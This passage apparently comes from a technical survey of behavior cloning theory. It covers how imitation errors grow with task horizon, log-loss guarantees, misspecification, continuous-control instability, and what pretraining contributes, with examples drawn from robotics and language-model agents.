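The older analysis uses the same kind of argument to bound ε by about log(|Π|/δ)/n, then multiplies by T². But this combines two worst cases that can't occur together. After training, ε can be that large only if the learner's disagreements are concentrated in a few runs, with nearly every step of those runs wrong. The loss comes near εT² only when the disagreements are scattered, so that each one ruins a different run. In that case, a demonstration of T steps has T chances to reveal a disagreement, and training would have eliminated the policy unless ε were smaller by a factor of T.

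Suppose there are a million candidate policies, δ = 5%, n = 10,000 demonstrations and a reward of up to 1 per step, so that R = T. The older bound is RT·log(|Π|/δ)/n, with its constant factor set to 1. At T = 100, it allows a loss of 16.8 out of 100, while the newer bound allows 1.4. At T = 400, the limits are 269 and 5.6 out of 400. To guarantee a loss below 5% of the total reward, the older bound requires about 33,600 demonstrations at T = 100 and 134,500 at T = 400. The newer bound requires 2,800 at either horizon.

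The counting argument does not depend on log loss. Foster and colleagues acknowledge that minimizing the number of wrong actions gives the same rate when the expert is one of the candidate policies and all of them are deterministic. Log loss is more useful in practice because it also works for networks that output probabilities and experts whose actions vary.

They add that if training stops short of the lowest achievable log loss, the extra loss of reward is proportional to R times the shortfall, with no factor of T. But this shortfall is the total over a whole demonstration, so if a network misses the optimum by a fixed amount per action, its shortfall is T times that amount and the factor of T returns.

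### Shared and separate weights

Even when the horizon T does not appear explicitly in the bound, the bound can depend on it through log|Π|, where Π is the set of candidate policies. *Parameter sharing* means using the same network weights to choose the action at every step, so the number of candidate policies need not grow with T. If each step has its own weights, that number can grow exponentially with T. For example, with 10 states and two actions, there are 2¹⁰ deterministic rules for a single step. If the policy uses the same rule at every step, log|Π| is 6.9. If it can use a different rule at each of 100 steps, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible policies and log|Π| is 693.

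The table shows how the upper bound on loss grows for a deterministic expert, ignoring constants. L is log|Π| with shared weights, and L₁ is the logarithm of the number of rules available at a single step. *Sparse* reward means the total reward has a fixed maximum, and *dense* reward means every step can earn up to 1.

| | Shared weights | Separate weights for each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse reward (R fixed) | R·L/n | R·L₁·T/n |
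| Dense reward (R = T) | L·T/n | L₁·T²/n |

The lower bound of |S|T²/n by Rajaraman and colleagues belongs in the bottom right cell. Their expert can follow a different rule at every step, so a learner that sees it act in some state at step 7 learns nothing about what it would do in the same state at step 8.

Their worst-case environment is built to exploit this. Whenever the learner copies the expert, the next state is drawn at random. All the useful states but one are rare, with a probability of 1/(n + 1) each. Any other action leads to a bad state that has no exit and earns nothing. For a given rare state and step, there is about a 37% chance that none of the n demonstrations shows what the expert does there. At every step, the learner's chance of reaching a state with no demonstration for that step is therefore of the order of |S|/n, and after a wrong guess it earns nothing for the rest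 of the task. Adding this up over T steps gives the quadratic loss.

Now suppose that the expert follows the same rule at every step and the policy class contains only such rules. The learner can then use all nT recorded actions to learn one rule, and the chance that it has never seen the expert act in a given rare state falls to about e^(−T), or about 1 in 22,000 at T = 10. The quadratic loss disappears with the same environment and the same number of demonstrations.

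A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, falls between these two cases. It can behave differently at step 8 than at step 7 because it takes in the whole history, but it uses the same weights at every step. Foster and colleagues count this as parameter sharing.

With dense reward, no method can do better than linear growth for every policy class. Foster and colleagues prove this with two states, one of them rare. A run starts in the rare state with probability 1/(56n) and stays wherever it started. A learner usually won't see the rare state in n runs, so it has to guess the right action there, and a wrong guess can lose up to T in reward. Asking the expert for advice during the learner's own runs doesn't help, since those runs almost never start in the rare state either.

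This result narrows DAgger's theoretical advantage. When all time steps share weights, interactive methods can't improve on behavior cloning's horizon dependence across all policy classes, even if a single mistake is easy to correct. They still can when each step has separate weights. Foster and colleagues also construct small examples in which interaction helps for reasons unrelated to the horizon, such as an expert whose first move is very hard to imitate but whose later correction is easy to learn.

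### Experts whose actions vary

Human programmers and language models don't always do the same thing in the same situation. Suppose an expert randomly lists the directory half of the time before opening a file. Two copies of this expert, choosing independently at ten such points, will disagree at least once 99.9% of the time. The chance of any disagreement is therefore a poor measure of error for such an expert, because even a perfect copy would score badly.

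For such experts, Foster and colleagues use a quantity σ² that measures how much the expert's own random choices affect its results. At each step, one compares the reward the expert can expect before choosing its action with the reward it can expect afterwards. Squaring the differences, averaging them over the expert's runs and summing them over the steps gives σ². Up to constants, the bound becomes

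loss ≤ √(σ²·log(|Π|/δ)/n) + R·log(n)·log(|Π|/δ)/n

If the expert varies only between equally good actions, σ² is zero and the first term vanishes.

In the worst case, σ² is as large as R². With dense reward, the upper bound on loss is then about T·√(log|Π|/n), so guaranteeing a total loss below a fixed amount takes a number of demonstrations that grows as T², even with shared weights and log loss. A matching lower bound holds for an environment with only three states, two actions and two candidate policies, and it also applies to interactive methods. The number of demonstrations grows linearly in T instead if no single choice by the expert can change the later reward by more than a fixed amount.

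The required number of demonstrations grows with the square of T when the permitted total loss is fixed. If the permitted loss is instead a fixed share of the total reward, the number doesn't depend on T, even in this worst case. Halving that share requires four times as many demonstrations, compared with twice as many for a deterministic expert.

Rajaraman and colleagues had already analyzed log loss for experts whose actions vary, in environments with a finite list of states and separate rules for each step. In that setting, minimizing log loss means copying the frequencies with which the expert chose each action. They proved that the average loss is then at most about |S|T²·log(n)/n. Apart from the logarithm, this bound shrinks as 1/n, which is a faster rate, but Foster and colleagues expect that the rate depends on the small finite list of states and won't carry over to general policy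 classes.

All these results compare the learner with the expert as recorded, including its slips. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) considers a learner that has to match the expert as it would be without the slips. If a share η of the recorded actions are random slips, the number of demonstrations required can grow like (1 − η)^(−T), because (1 − η)^T is the chance that a demonstration contains no slips. For η = 2%, that factor is about 7.5 at T = 100 and about 24,000 at T = 500. At some horizons, a dataset of agent transcripts with occasional slips may therefore be large enough to train a good imitator of the expert as recorded, but too small to train one that matches the expert without the slips.

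### Experiments with networks trained from scratch

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction in four environments where they could vary the horizon. In each one they recorded an expert network and trained an imitator, starting from random weights. The imitator had the same architecture as the expert, so some setting of its weights would reproduce the expert exactly. They scaled the rewards so that the expert earned at most 1 on average at every horizon. They could therefore test whether the loss stayed flat as the horizon grew, as the theory predicts for sparse reward and shared weights.

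In Walker2d, a simulated two-legged figure learns to walk by controlling its joints. The expert was a small network trained by reinforcement learning, and in the demonstrations it always took its most likely action. As the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps, the imitator's loss for a given number of demonstrations hardly changed. In Beamrider, an Atari shooting game that the player sees as images, the loss fell somewhat as the horizon grew. Foster and colleagues suggest that it fell because longer demonstrations contain more examples of the expert's behavior. Their theorem allows the loss to fall, since it only sets an upper limit.

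In the Car environment, a car moves forward one row of a grid per step and changes lanes to avoid obstacles. It can go no further if it hits an obstacle or the edge, and it earns a reward only for reaching the goal. The loss in this environment rose slightly with the horizon.

It rose clearly in Dyck, the test closest to language modeling. A small transformer receives the beginning of a string of round, square and curly brackets and must complete it so that every bracket closes in the right order. It earns 1 for a valid string and 0 otherwise. The transformer uses the architecture of GPT-2, an early language model, reduced to six layers. Foster and colleagues trained the expert from scratch as well.

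The theorem predicts a flat loss when only the number of steps changes, but in Dyck the task changes too. For each horizon T, Foster and colleagues trained a separate expert on strings that needed exactly T more symbols. Completing longer strings requires a more complicated rule, so the policy class must be larger, and log|Π| grows with T. As a rough measure of complexity, they took the logarithm of the product of the sizes (norms) of the expert's weight matrices. This measure rose with the horizon in Dyck and much less in Car, which matches the pattern of losses. It is only a proxy for log|Π|, so the explanation is plausible but not established.

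The same complication affects the evidence from METR's longer tasks. The theorem removes the penalty for length itself, but an agent's losses can still grow with the horizon if longer tasks are also harder to learn.

The experiments are weaker evidence about what caused the flat curves. None included a network with separate weights for each step, so they don't test whether parameter sharing made the difference. Foster and colleagues compared log loss with squared error, an older training objective, in Walker2d and Car, and the two performed about equally well. In Walker2d, this may be because the expert's actions are continuous and the two objectives are nearly equivalent for the type of network they used. Separately, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) cites a proof that neither log loss nor counting wrong actions suffices for imitating deterministic experts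 when actions are continuous.

In Walker2d, however, error on held-out demonstrations predicted the imitator's reward well under log loss but not under squared error. Policies trained with squared error could have nearly the same held-out error and earn quite different rewards, although their Hellinger distance from the expert still predicted reward well.

### How well the result fits language-model agents

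The training of command-line agents closely matches this setup. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) describes the common method as behavior cloning on a stronger model's trajectories. The student uses the same weights at every turn and minimizes log loss on each of the teacher's actions, given the whole preceding history. It does not matter whether one counts turns or tokens, because the log loss of a command is the sum of the log losses of its tokens.

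Foster and colleagues apply their theorem to text generation. If a model's longer answers are worse, they expect the cause to be a large Hellinger distance from the expert, due for example to the architecture, data or optimization, rather than a basic limit of next-token prediction. This conflicts with LeCun's argument. In his formula p^T, the per-step success rate p is not a constant of the model, because training on longer demonstrations can raise it enough to offset the larger number of steps.

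The theorem applies only if the demonstrations are as long as the task. It compares agents trained on n short demonstrations with agents trained on n long ones, and gives no guarantee for an agent trained on 50-turn transcripts and then given a 500-turn task. If the training set mixes tasks of many lengths, the bound limits the average loss over the mixture, but not how much of that loss comes from the longest tasks. METR's curves show how a single agent performs on tasks of different lengths, so they don't test the theorem.

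Realizability is doubtful for many agents. A small model may be unable to reproduce a large teacher, and a human expert may act on knowledge that the transcript doesn't contain. Sriraman and colleagues note that the assumption is more reasonable when the teacher has the same architecture as the student and differs only in having had reinforcement learning. When realizability fails, the bound can again depend on the horizon, and *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds a barrier for next-token prediction that grows in proportion to T.

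The size of the policy class is an even more obvious problem. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each has up to 2 to the power of 112 billion possible settings, so log|Π| is about 78 billion. With 10,000 demonstrations, a pass-or-fail mark and the best case of a deterministic expert, the upper bound on the failure rate is 62 million, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 5% would take about 12 trillion demonstrations. Treating the weights as continuous does not avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) points out that the quantity that replaces log|Π| for such classes grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

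The final formula therefore can't explain why any particular agent does well. The inequality loss ≤ 4R·D² still holds for every policy when the expert is deterministic, regardless of network size or training method, so the remaining questions are why D² is small after so few demonstrations and whether it stays small as the demonstrations get longer. Pretraining could be part of the answer if it makes fine-tuning effectively choose among far fewer policies than the number of weights suggests.

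Slow error growth is not by itself evidence that pretraining helps. The imitators in Walker2d and Beamrider started from random weights and still showed no increase in loss over a tenfold range of horizons. The theorem relies only on limiting how often the agent departs from the expert, so it doesn't need the agent to behave sensibly after a mistake. To attribute slow error growth to pretraining, one would have to train a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one on the same demonstrations until they depart from the expert equally often, and then compare how much they lose after departing.

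## Imperfect models and continuous actions bring error growth back

The guarantee for log loss requires two conditions. Some setting of the network's weights must reproduce the expert exactly, and the learner must be able to match the expert's actions exactly. A small model that copies a large one may violate the first condition, and a robot arm violates the second because its actions are continuous. In either case, errors can again grow quickly with the horizon, though for different reasons.

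### When no setting of the weights fits the expert

This failure of realizability, called misspecification, can occur because the student model is too small, the context window cuts off early turns that the expert's choices depended on, or the expert knows something the transcript leaves out. Suppose a programmer already knows which of four configuration files contains a fault and opens that file first in every demonstration. If the task description doesn't identify the file, an agent trained on these transcripts can only guess. It opens a wrong file first in 75% of its runs, and no demonstration shows what to do next because the programmer never opened a wrong one.

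Dhruv Rohatgi and colleagues, in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, studied how much log loss adds to the error that such a student cannot avoid. Let ε² be the smallest squared Hellinger distance from the expert, measured over whole runs, that any policy in the class achieves. (In the classical bound, ε is instead a per-step error rate.) They proved that training with log loss can return a policy whose squared distance is of order ε²H, where H is the horizon, however many demonstrations it uses.

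If ε² = 0.001 and H = 100, the best student is at a squared distance of 0.001, but training may return one at about ε²H = 0.1, ignoring constants. When the expert is deterministic and the task is marked pass or fail, the inequality loss ≤ 4R·D² limits the extra failure rate to 40% for the returned student and 0.4% for the best one. If every step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the limit grows like ε²H², which is quadratic in H again. If the expert's actions vary, the loss can be proportional to D instead of D², so the growth from this source is slower, at √H, but starts from a higher level.

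### How log loss can select the worse student

In one example from their proof, training must choose between two students, A and B, of a deterministic teacher. Student A copies the teacher perfectly except on one rare kind of task, 0.1% of the total, where it gives the teacher's action a probability of only 10% at every step. Student B handles the rare tasks perfectly, but on a common kind of task, 23% of the total, it gets the first action wrong one time in five.

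Over 100 steps, A departs from the teacher on 0.1% of runs and B on 4.6%, so A is the better student. But A's log loss on a rare task is 2.3 per step, or 230 per run, which averages to 0.23 over all tasks. B's log loss on a common task is 0.22, which averages to 0.05. Selecting by log loss therefore favors B, and more demonstrations make that choice more certain.

Once A has spoiled a run at the first step, every remaining step adds to A's log loss, although the run can fail only once. The longer the task, the more common B's fault can be while B still has the lower log loss. The proof uses this by making the common tasks more frequent as H grows. In the table, A's fault always affects 0.1% of tasks, and the last column gives B's squared Hellinger distance divided by A's.

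| Steps (H) | Share of common tasks | Log loss of A | Log loss of B | Runs on which B departs | Ratio of squared distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.6% | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.9% | 4.9 |
| 100 | 23% | 0.23 | 0.05 | 4.6% | 24 |
| 400 | 92% | 0.92 | 0.21 | 18% | 97 |

The class contains only two policies, so parameter sharing, which kept the bound flat in the realizable case, offers no protection here.

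### The approximation factor

Rohatgi and colleagues measure this effect by the *approximation factor* C_apx, the smallest number for which a training method guarantees

D²(learned policy) ≤ C_apx · ε² + (statistical error)

The statistical error shrinks to zero as the number of demonstrations grows, but the first term does not. With C_apx = 1, the method would eventually find the best policy in the class. In the table, log loss has factors of at least 4.9, 24 and 97.

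In principle, a method called the ρ-estimator achieves a constant factor at every horizon by comparing each candidate policy with every rival on whole demonstrations. If x is the candidate's probability for a run divided by the rival's, the candidate's penalty for that run is (1 − √x)/(1 + √x). The method totals each candidate's penalties against each rival and chooses the candidate whose largest total is lowest. In the example with 100 steps, A's penalty against B is 1 on a rare task and −0.056 on a common one, which averages −0.012 across runs, so the method selects A. Because each penalty lies between −1 and 1, one disastrous run can no longer outweigh hundreds of small faults. But the method must search over pairs of policies, which makes it impractical for a large network.

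Log loss has a factor of about H·log W, where W is the largest ratio between the expert's probability for an action and the student's. If the student can give zero probability to an action the expert takes, W and the factor are both infinite. In distillation, where a student learns from a teacher model, the teacher's probabilities are often available. Mixing a tiny share of them into the student's before taking the logarithm removes the dependence on W, apart from a logarithmic term. The factor of H remains.

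No other per-step objective does better in the worst case. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method that fits the policy one step at a time has a factor of at least order H, even when given the expert's full policy. The bound also covers the step-by-step interactive scheme that Ross and Bagnell tried before DAgger. However, the proof uses separate weights for each step and an ε² of 2^(−H). At H = 100 that is about 10⁻³⁰, which would still be negligible if multiplied by a hundred. The result rules out a better general guarantee for next-token training, but the two-student example is stronger evidence that log loss can cause noticeable harm.

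Abandoning per-step objectives has limited benefit if the algorithm must also be fast. Rohatgi and colleagues studied simplified language models that learn a single set of weights on top of fixed features. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can reduce the factor to a constant, or even to something that grows more slowly than every power of H. This does not rule out a factor such as √H. For a vocabulary of two tokens, they found an algorithm that learns the sequence in blocks of K steps and achieves a factor of about H/K, but the computation it needs rises steeply with K. The impossibility result does not cover students that can see the teacher's probabilities, so distillation may have more room for improvement.

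All these factors depend on how one measures error. Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2026), in *Reverse-KL Policy Distillation*, cite a recent proof that log loss has a constant factor when error is measured by forward KL divergence, which is the student's expected log loss on the expert's runs minus the expert's own. B is the better student by that measure, at 0.05 against 0.23, so choosing it is not a training error. A user who counts failed tasks would still consider B worse, because it departs from the teacher 46 times as often. Liu and colleagues' own guarantees use reverse KL, which averages over the student's runs instead of the expert's. Their formulas do not contain H explicitly, but Liu and colleagues warn that the constants may grow with it.

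### Why continuous control is harsher

A robot's state and actions are lists of real numbers, such as joint angles and motor torques, so a learned controller will almost never output exactly the numbers the expert would have chosen. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) illustrates this with learning a function on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds 1. From n exact examples, a learner can get within about 1/n of the right value on average, but in the worst case it is exactly right only at those examples.

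The learner then disagrees with the expert 100% of the time, and the classical bound εT² becomes T², which exceeds the largest possible cost. The log-loss theorem also fails, because its proof relies on runs in which learner and expert never disagree. Engineers therefore measure the distance between the learner's action and the expert's, and how much this error grows when the learner is in control.

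A learner's error in use can be exponentially larger than its error on the expert's states, even in a system that looks safe. Simchowitz and colleagues study systems where the effect of any small push fades at a geometric rate, both under the expert's control and under no control. They restrict the learner to simple policies, meaning smooth ones that depend only on the current state and whose randomness, if any, does not vary with that state. Some learner can make its error on the expert's states small. But for every method that returns a simple policy, there is a system in the family where the error in use over H steps is at least 1.05^H times as large, up to a constant and a ceiling. That factor is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200.

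The core of the proof uses two possible systems, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which one is real. The state has two directions. The expert demonstrates how to act along one of them but never strays along the other, so the learner must choose its own response there, with strength a. With the proof's free parameter set to 0.4, every step multiplies a small error in the undemonstrated direction by 1.4 + a in the first system and by a − 0.9 in the second. The error shrinks only if the multiplier lies between −1 and 1. That requires a between −2.4 and −0.4 in the first system and between −0.1 and 1.9 in the second, so no value works for both. The best compromise, a = −0.25, still lets errors grow by 15% per step in either system, which turns an error of 0.001 into one larger than 1 within 50 steps.

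Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would not imitate the expert. When the learner copies the expert's action in the demonstrated direction, it cancels an interaction that had kept the first system stable. The instability therefore comes from combining an imperfect policy with feedback. In experiments on such a system, the cloned policy's error when deployed rose during training while its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and random actions did better than every learned policy.

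The restriction to simple policies matters in a one-dimensional version where only the sign of the system's response is unknown, because a policy with memory can infer the sign from the result of its first action and then cancel the error. But if the system is unstable without control and has enough dimensions, errors can grow like 2^H for any method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations, even if it uses the full history.

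### Action chunking and noise injection

*Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2026) proved that two common robotics practices prevent this exponential growth, under different conditions.

In *action chunking*, the policy looks at the state once, predicts several actions and executes them without looking again. If the system is stable on its own, an existing error fades while the chunk runs, because the policy cannot react to the error and amplify it. For example, if each new look at the state can multiply the error by 5 and each step without feedback multiplies it by 0.8, a chunk of eight steps is enough to shrink the error overall, since 5 × 0.8⁸ is about 0.84. The required length grows only with the logarithm of the amplification. With long enough chunks, Zhang and colleagues bound the total squared error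 in use by a constant times the squared error on demonstrations, whatever the horizon.

On a simulated task of assembling a frame and hanging a tool on it, executing longer chunks of actions raised the success rate sharply. Training a policy to predict many actions had much less effect if the policy still observed the state before each one. But in HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot that is unstable without feedback, chunking severely hurt performance.

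*Noise injection* works even in unstable systems, provided that the expert can stabilize them and that the dynamics and policies are smooth. While the expert demonstrates, the trainer adds random noise to the actions the robot carries out but records the actions the expert intended. The recordings show how the expert corrects small deviations. Noise pushes the system furthest in the directions where errors grow fastest, so the learner gets the most examples of correcting those errors. Zhang and colleagues mix these recordings with undisturbed ones, because noise also shifts the average path away from the expert's normal one. Their bound on the squared error in deployment, relative to the error on the mixed data, grows linearly with the horizon.

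Recording the noisy actions instead of the intended ones ruined performance in HalfCheetah. With the intended actions, noise injection did about as well as DAgger, even though the trainer collected all the data in one round and never ran the learned policy. Learners that need examples of recovery therefore do not always need repeated interaction with the expert.

### What carries over to language agents

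When a coding agent issues exactly the same test command as its teacher in the same environment, it receives the same output, so no small error remains for the next step to amplify. A language model can also learn to give the right token a probability very close to 1, so its chance of completing a run without any disagreement can be high. The log-loss theorem requires this, and a continuous controller cannot achieve it. The exponential lower bounds do not apply to ordinary text and tool calls.

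Discrete outputs are not enough by themselves, though, because error growth also depends on whether small differences in an action change its effect. A language model that controls a robot arm by choosing among 256 positions per joint still makes rounding errors, because the arm's true range of positions is continuous, and Simchowitz and colleagues point out that such errors can also compound exponentially. Small errors matter less for an agent that clicks on a screen, because a click anywhere on a button has the same effect.

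Exact matching also protects an agent only until its first real mistake. After that, the classical worst case remains possible.

Lessons from robotics therefore apply only partly to language-model agents. The case for recording how an expert recovers from disturbances applies well to coding agents, which also need to know what to do after a bad edit. The stability argument for action chunking does not apply, because a bad edit stays in the file until someone reverts it. An agent that issues eight commands without reading the results gains nothing from the delay and misses the error messages. Zhang and colleagues compare stability to recoverability, the property that makes μ small in DAgger's guarantee, but recovery in a software project usually takes a deliberate action.

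### Are larger models less misspecified?

The ε²H result suggests one reason large pretrained agents succeed. A larger network can represent more policies, so its best policy should be closer to the expert, leaving less error for log loss to amplify. If ε² falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, ε²H at 100 steps falls from 0.1 to 0.001. Rohatgi and colleagues cite a growing body of empirical work that attributes error amplification to misspecification, and their theorem shows that this mechanism is possible.

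The theorem does not show that the mechanism explains the difference between small and large agents. It concerns the worst case, and nobody knows ε² for a real agent, since measuring it would require finding the best setting of the network's weights. A lower ε² also reduces error at every horizon without changing how the guarantee grows with H. A larger network also has a larger policy class, which loosens the statistical part of the bound.

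The explanation also accounts for the effect of model size better than that of pretraining. If training can change all the weights, a pretrained network and a randomly initialized one with the same architecture can represent the same policies, so their ε² is identical. Pretraining can affect which of these policies training finds from limited demonstrations, but it does not change the misspecification.

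Sriraman and colleagues propose that random mistakes by the teacher explain why training on a teacher's feedback about the student's own outputs often beats ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's transcripts. Some researchers attribute this gap to misspecification, but they note that it also appears when student and teacher share an architecture, so that the student could in principle copy the teacher exactly. In their experiments on modular addition and school mathematics problems, feedback on the student's outputs gave a large advantage when the teacher was noisy, and the methods performed more similarly when it was not.

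A larger model also doesn't help with misspecification caused by missing information. If the transcript never shows how the programmer knew which of the four files to open, a model a hundred times larger still opens the wrong one on three runs out of four.

One could test the conjecture by training students of several sizes on the same teacher's transcripts, adding demonstrations until more no longer help. Any remaining error comes from misspecification or imperfect optimization. The conjecture would have direct support if this error grew more slowly with the horizon in larger students and was almost zero in a student with the teacher's architecture.

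## What pretraining teaches about states the demonstrations never reach

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so pretraining can affect how an agent behaves in situations that no demonstration contains. Pretraining text and code include mistakes, error messages and repairs. Forum users post errors that others explain, and project histories contain changes that break a program followed by changes that fix it. A model that has learned to predict such material may act sensibly after a bad edit, even if every demonstration in its fine-tuning data is flawless. A central feature of the classical worst case is that the learner has no information about states that the demonstrations miss, which would not be true of this model.

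Researchers often call this *coverage*, but the word can refer to three claims. The first is that a pretrained agent makes fewer or less harmful errors in off-track states, which would lower δ or raise r in the two-state model. The second is that it generalizes better to new tasks. The third is that it needs fewer demonstrations, because fine-tuning a pretrained model means selecting from a simpler set of policies. Only the first bears directly on compounding, because the other two only reduce ε.

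Testing the off-track claim requires comparing a pretrained network with a randomly initialized one that departs from the expert equally often. Most of the published evidence is about the other two claims.

### Fewer policies to choose from

For a model with 7 billion weights, the log-loss bound required about 12 trillion demonstrations, because it counted every possible setting of the weights. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, measured how much of that freedom fine-tuning needs. They write the model's weights as

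θ = θ₀ + P(z)

where θ₀ is the pretrained weights, z is a short list of d numbers, and P is a fixed random map that spreads those numbers over all the weights. Training adjusts only z. The *intrinsic dimension* of a task is the smallest d with which this restricted training reaches 90% of the score of ordinary fine-tuning.

Aghajanyan and colleagues found that RoBERTa-Large, a language model with hundreds of millions of weights, could learn whether two sentences are paraphrases by training only 207 numbers, and could learn a similar task with questions by training 774. They also pretrained a smaller RoBERTa from scratch and measured, every 10,000 updates, how many numbers it needed for each of six tasks. The count kept falling, although the pretraining data included none of those tasks. Larger pretrained models also tended to need fewer numbers than smaller ones.

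If an agent's task needed only 207 numbers of 16 bits each, the logarithm of the number of policies would drop from 78 billion to about 2,300. With 10,000 demonstrations, the bound on the failure rate would be 1.8, which is uninformative because a failure rate cannot exceed 1. About 370,000 demonstrations would lower the bound to 0.05.

This calculation is optimistic. A restricted set of policies that reaches only 90% of the full score may not contain the expert's policy, so realizability can fail and the bound can depend on the horizon again. Ordinary fine-tuning also isn't restricted to a random subspace. Finally, judging a pair of sentences takes one decision, whereas an agent makes many.

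Later work has found even smaller numbers. *Neural Thickets* (2026) cites a result by Morris and colleagues in which a model learned mathematical reasoning tasks by changing only 13 parameters. The dimension also depends on the training text. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) links a lower dimension to solutions that spell out effective reasoning. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) finds a similar effect in a language model with 4.4 million parameters, but warns against extending its result from one small model and one task to large language models.

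A low intrinsic dimension could explain why an agent so rarely departs from its expert after training on a few thousand demonstrations, but not what the agent does once it has departed.

### Pretrained and random weights compared

*Pre-Trained Language Models for Interactive Decision-Making* (Li, Puig and colleagues, 2022) makes nearly the comparison needed to test the off-track claim. Its agents worked in VirtualHome, a simulated household with goals such as putting two apples in the fridge. A planning program with privileged knowledge of the environment supplied the demonstrations. One policy started from GPT-2's weights, and another with the same architecture started from random weights. Some test tasks were similar to those in training, and others were new combinations. For example, plates and fridges both appeared in training goals, but never the goal of putting a plate in a fridge.

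An earlier study, *Learning to Generalize for Sequential Decision Making* (Yin, Weischedel and May, 2020), used text games in which the player cooks from a recipe. A small network learned to play by reinforcement learning, then served as the teacher. The students were BERT, an early pretrained language model, and the same network with random weights. Some students learned to predict the teacher's numerical rating of each action, and others to pick the teacher's preferred action, which is closer to behavior cloning. The table gives the success rate in VirtualHome and the share of available points in the cooking games.

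| Test | Pretrained weights | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| VirtualHome, familiar kinds of task | 87.6% | 90.8% |
| VirtualHome, new combinations | 58.2% | 47.0% |
| Cooking games, student predicts ratings | 77% | 69% |
| Cooking games, student picks actions | 71% | 60% |

In VirtualHome, pretraining improved performance by 11.2 percentage points on new combinations. (Li and colleagues also report a gain of 43.6%, but that compares their policy with networks of other designs.) Pretraining did not help at all on familiar tasks. Each policy also faces the consequences of its own mistakes on those tasks, so a large improvement in off-track behavior should have shown up there too. Such an improvement could have been hidden if the policy with random weights made fewer first mistakes, and Li and colleagues did not measure ε separately.

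Another result from the same study suggests that the agent isn't drawing on remembered accounts of how people act. Li and colleagues scrambled the vocabulary, so that an instruction to put a fork on a table became a string of unrelated words. With 500 demonstrations, the pretrained policy did somewhat worse on new combinations with scrambled text than with ordinary text (18.6% against 22.2%). With 20,000 demonstrations, the results were nearly equal (58.8% against 58.2%). The benefit of pretraining here therefore seems to come largely from a general ability to process sequences, though a larger model might make more use of what the words mean. The policy could also choose only from currently valid actions, so the tasks involved few of the error messages and repairs that coding agents deal with.

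In the cooking games, pretraining helped even on familiar kinds of task, but the training data make it hard to attribute this gain to better off-track behavior. While recording games for the students, the teacher sometimes acted at random, at a rate that varied between games. Both students therefore received the teacher's advice for many off-track states, much as in noise injection. Yin and colleagues found that the students with BERT's weights less often ruined a dish by preparing an ingredient the wrong way, such as on the barbecue instead of the stove. Such a mistake ends the game, so at least part of the benefit came from avoiding fatal errors rather than from recovering after mistakes.

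On treasure-hunt games, which none of the players had trained on, the best BERT student scored 57% and the teacher 33%. In one game the teacher kept locking and unlocking the same box, while the BERT student opened a series of containers in the right order. Pretraining may not explain all of this improvement, because a small student network without pretraining scored 46%. Yin and colleagues attribute the small network's score mostly to chance. It rated the available actions nearly equally, so it chose more randomly, and random choices can get an agent out of a loop without any knowledge of how to escape when, as in these games, mistakes are reversible.

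Robot policies show a larger effect. Many now start from a vision-language model, which has learned from images paired with text. In *VLM4VLA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three such networks from random weights on the same robot demonstrations as their pretrained counterparts, and the networks performed much worse on both benchmarks. One benchmark, Calvin, uses scenes whose colors and layout differ from those in training, and a policy that misreads an unfamiliar scene will err from the first step. The drop on Calvin is therefore again evidence about generalization.

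Calvin also shows roughly how errors compound, because the robot has to complete five tasks in a row, each starting where the last one ended. The published success rates imply the following chances of completing each task, given that the robot completed all the earlier ones.

| Policy | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 94% | 92% | 93% | 94% | 91% |
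| OpenVLA | 79% | 81% | 77% | 74% | 67% |

The first policy does about equally well throughout. OpenVLA gets worse on later tasks, even though the runs that reach them should be the easier ones. Later tasks may be harder for a weaker policy, but we would also expect this decline if small deviations in earlier tasks left the objects in awkward positions. Both policies are pretrained, so pretraining alone does not prevent this kind of decline.

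*LA4VLA* (2026) reports that pretraining robot policies on instructions and actions, without images, made them perform better and handle degraded images better than policies with the same fine-tuning but not this pretraining. The demonstrations lack degraded images, but the policy's own mistakes don't cause the degradation. Tests on new tasks and new scenes have the same limitation. A new task starts with a clean history, while a coding agent that has edited the wrong file has to continue from a history and a project that its error has changed.

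### Mistakes and corrections in the training text

Whether pretraining prepares a model for states the demonstrations never reach depends on what the training text contains. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, note that people who find a mistake in an article they are writing usually delete it. Readers and language models therefore see only the corrected version.

To find out how much this matters, they generated school-style mathematics problems by computer. Each solution computes one quantity after another, and the typical mistake is to start on a quantity before the values it depends on are known. They trained some models only on correct solutions and others on solutions with false starts, each followed by a marker for going back and then the correct step. All the models were trained on the same amount of text, using problems with up to 15 operations, and then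 tested on problems with 23.

On that test, models trained on correct solutions got 78% right. When each step in the training solutions had a 50% chance of being preceded by a false start, accuracy rose to about 94%. Models trained with a 20% false-start rate went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, so they had not learned to make mistakes all the time.

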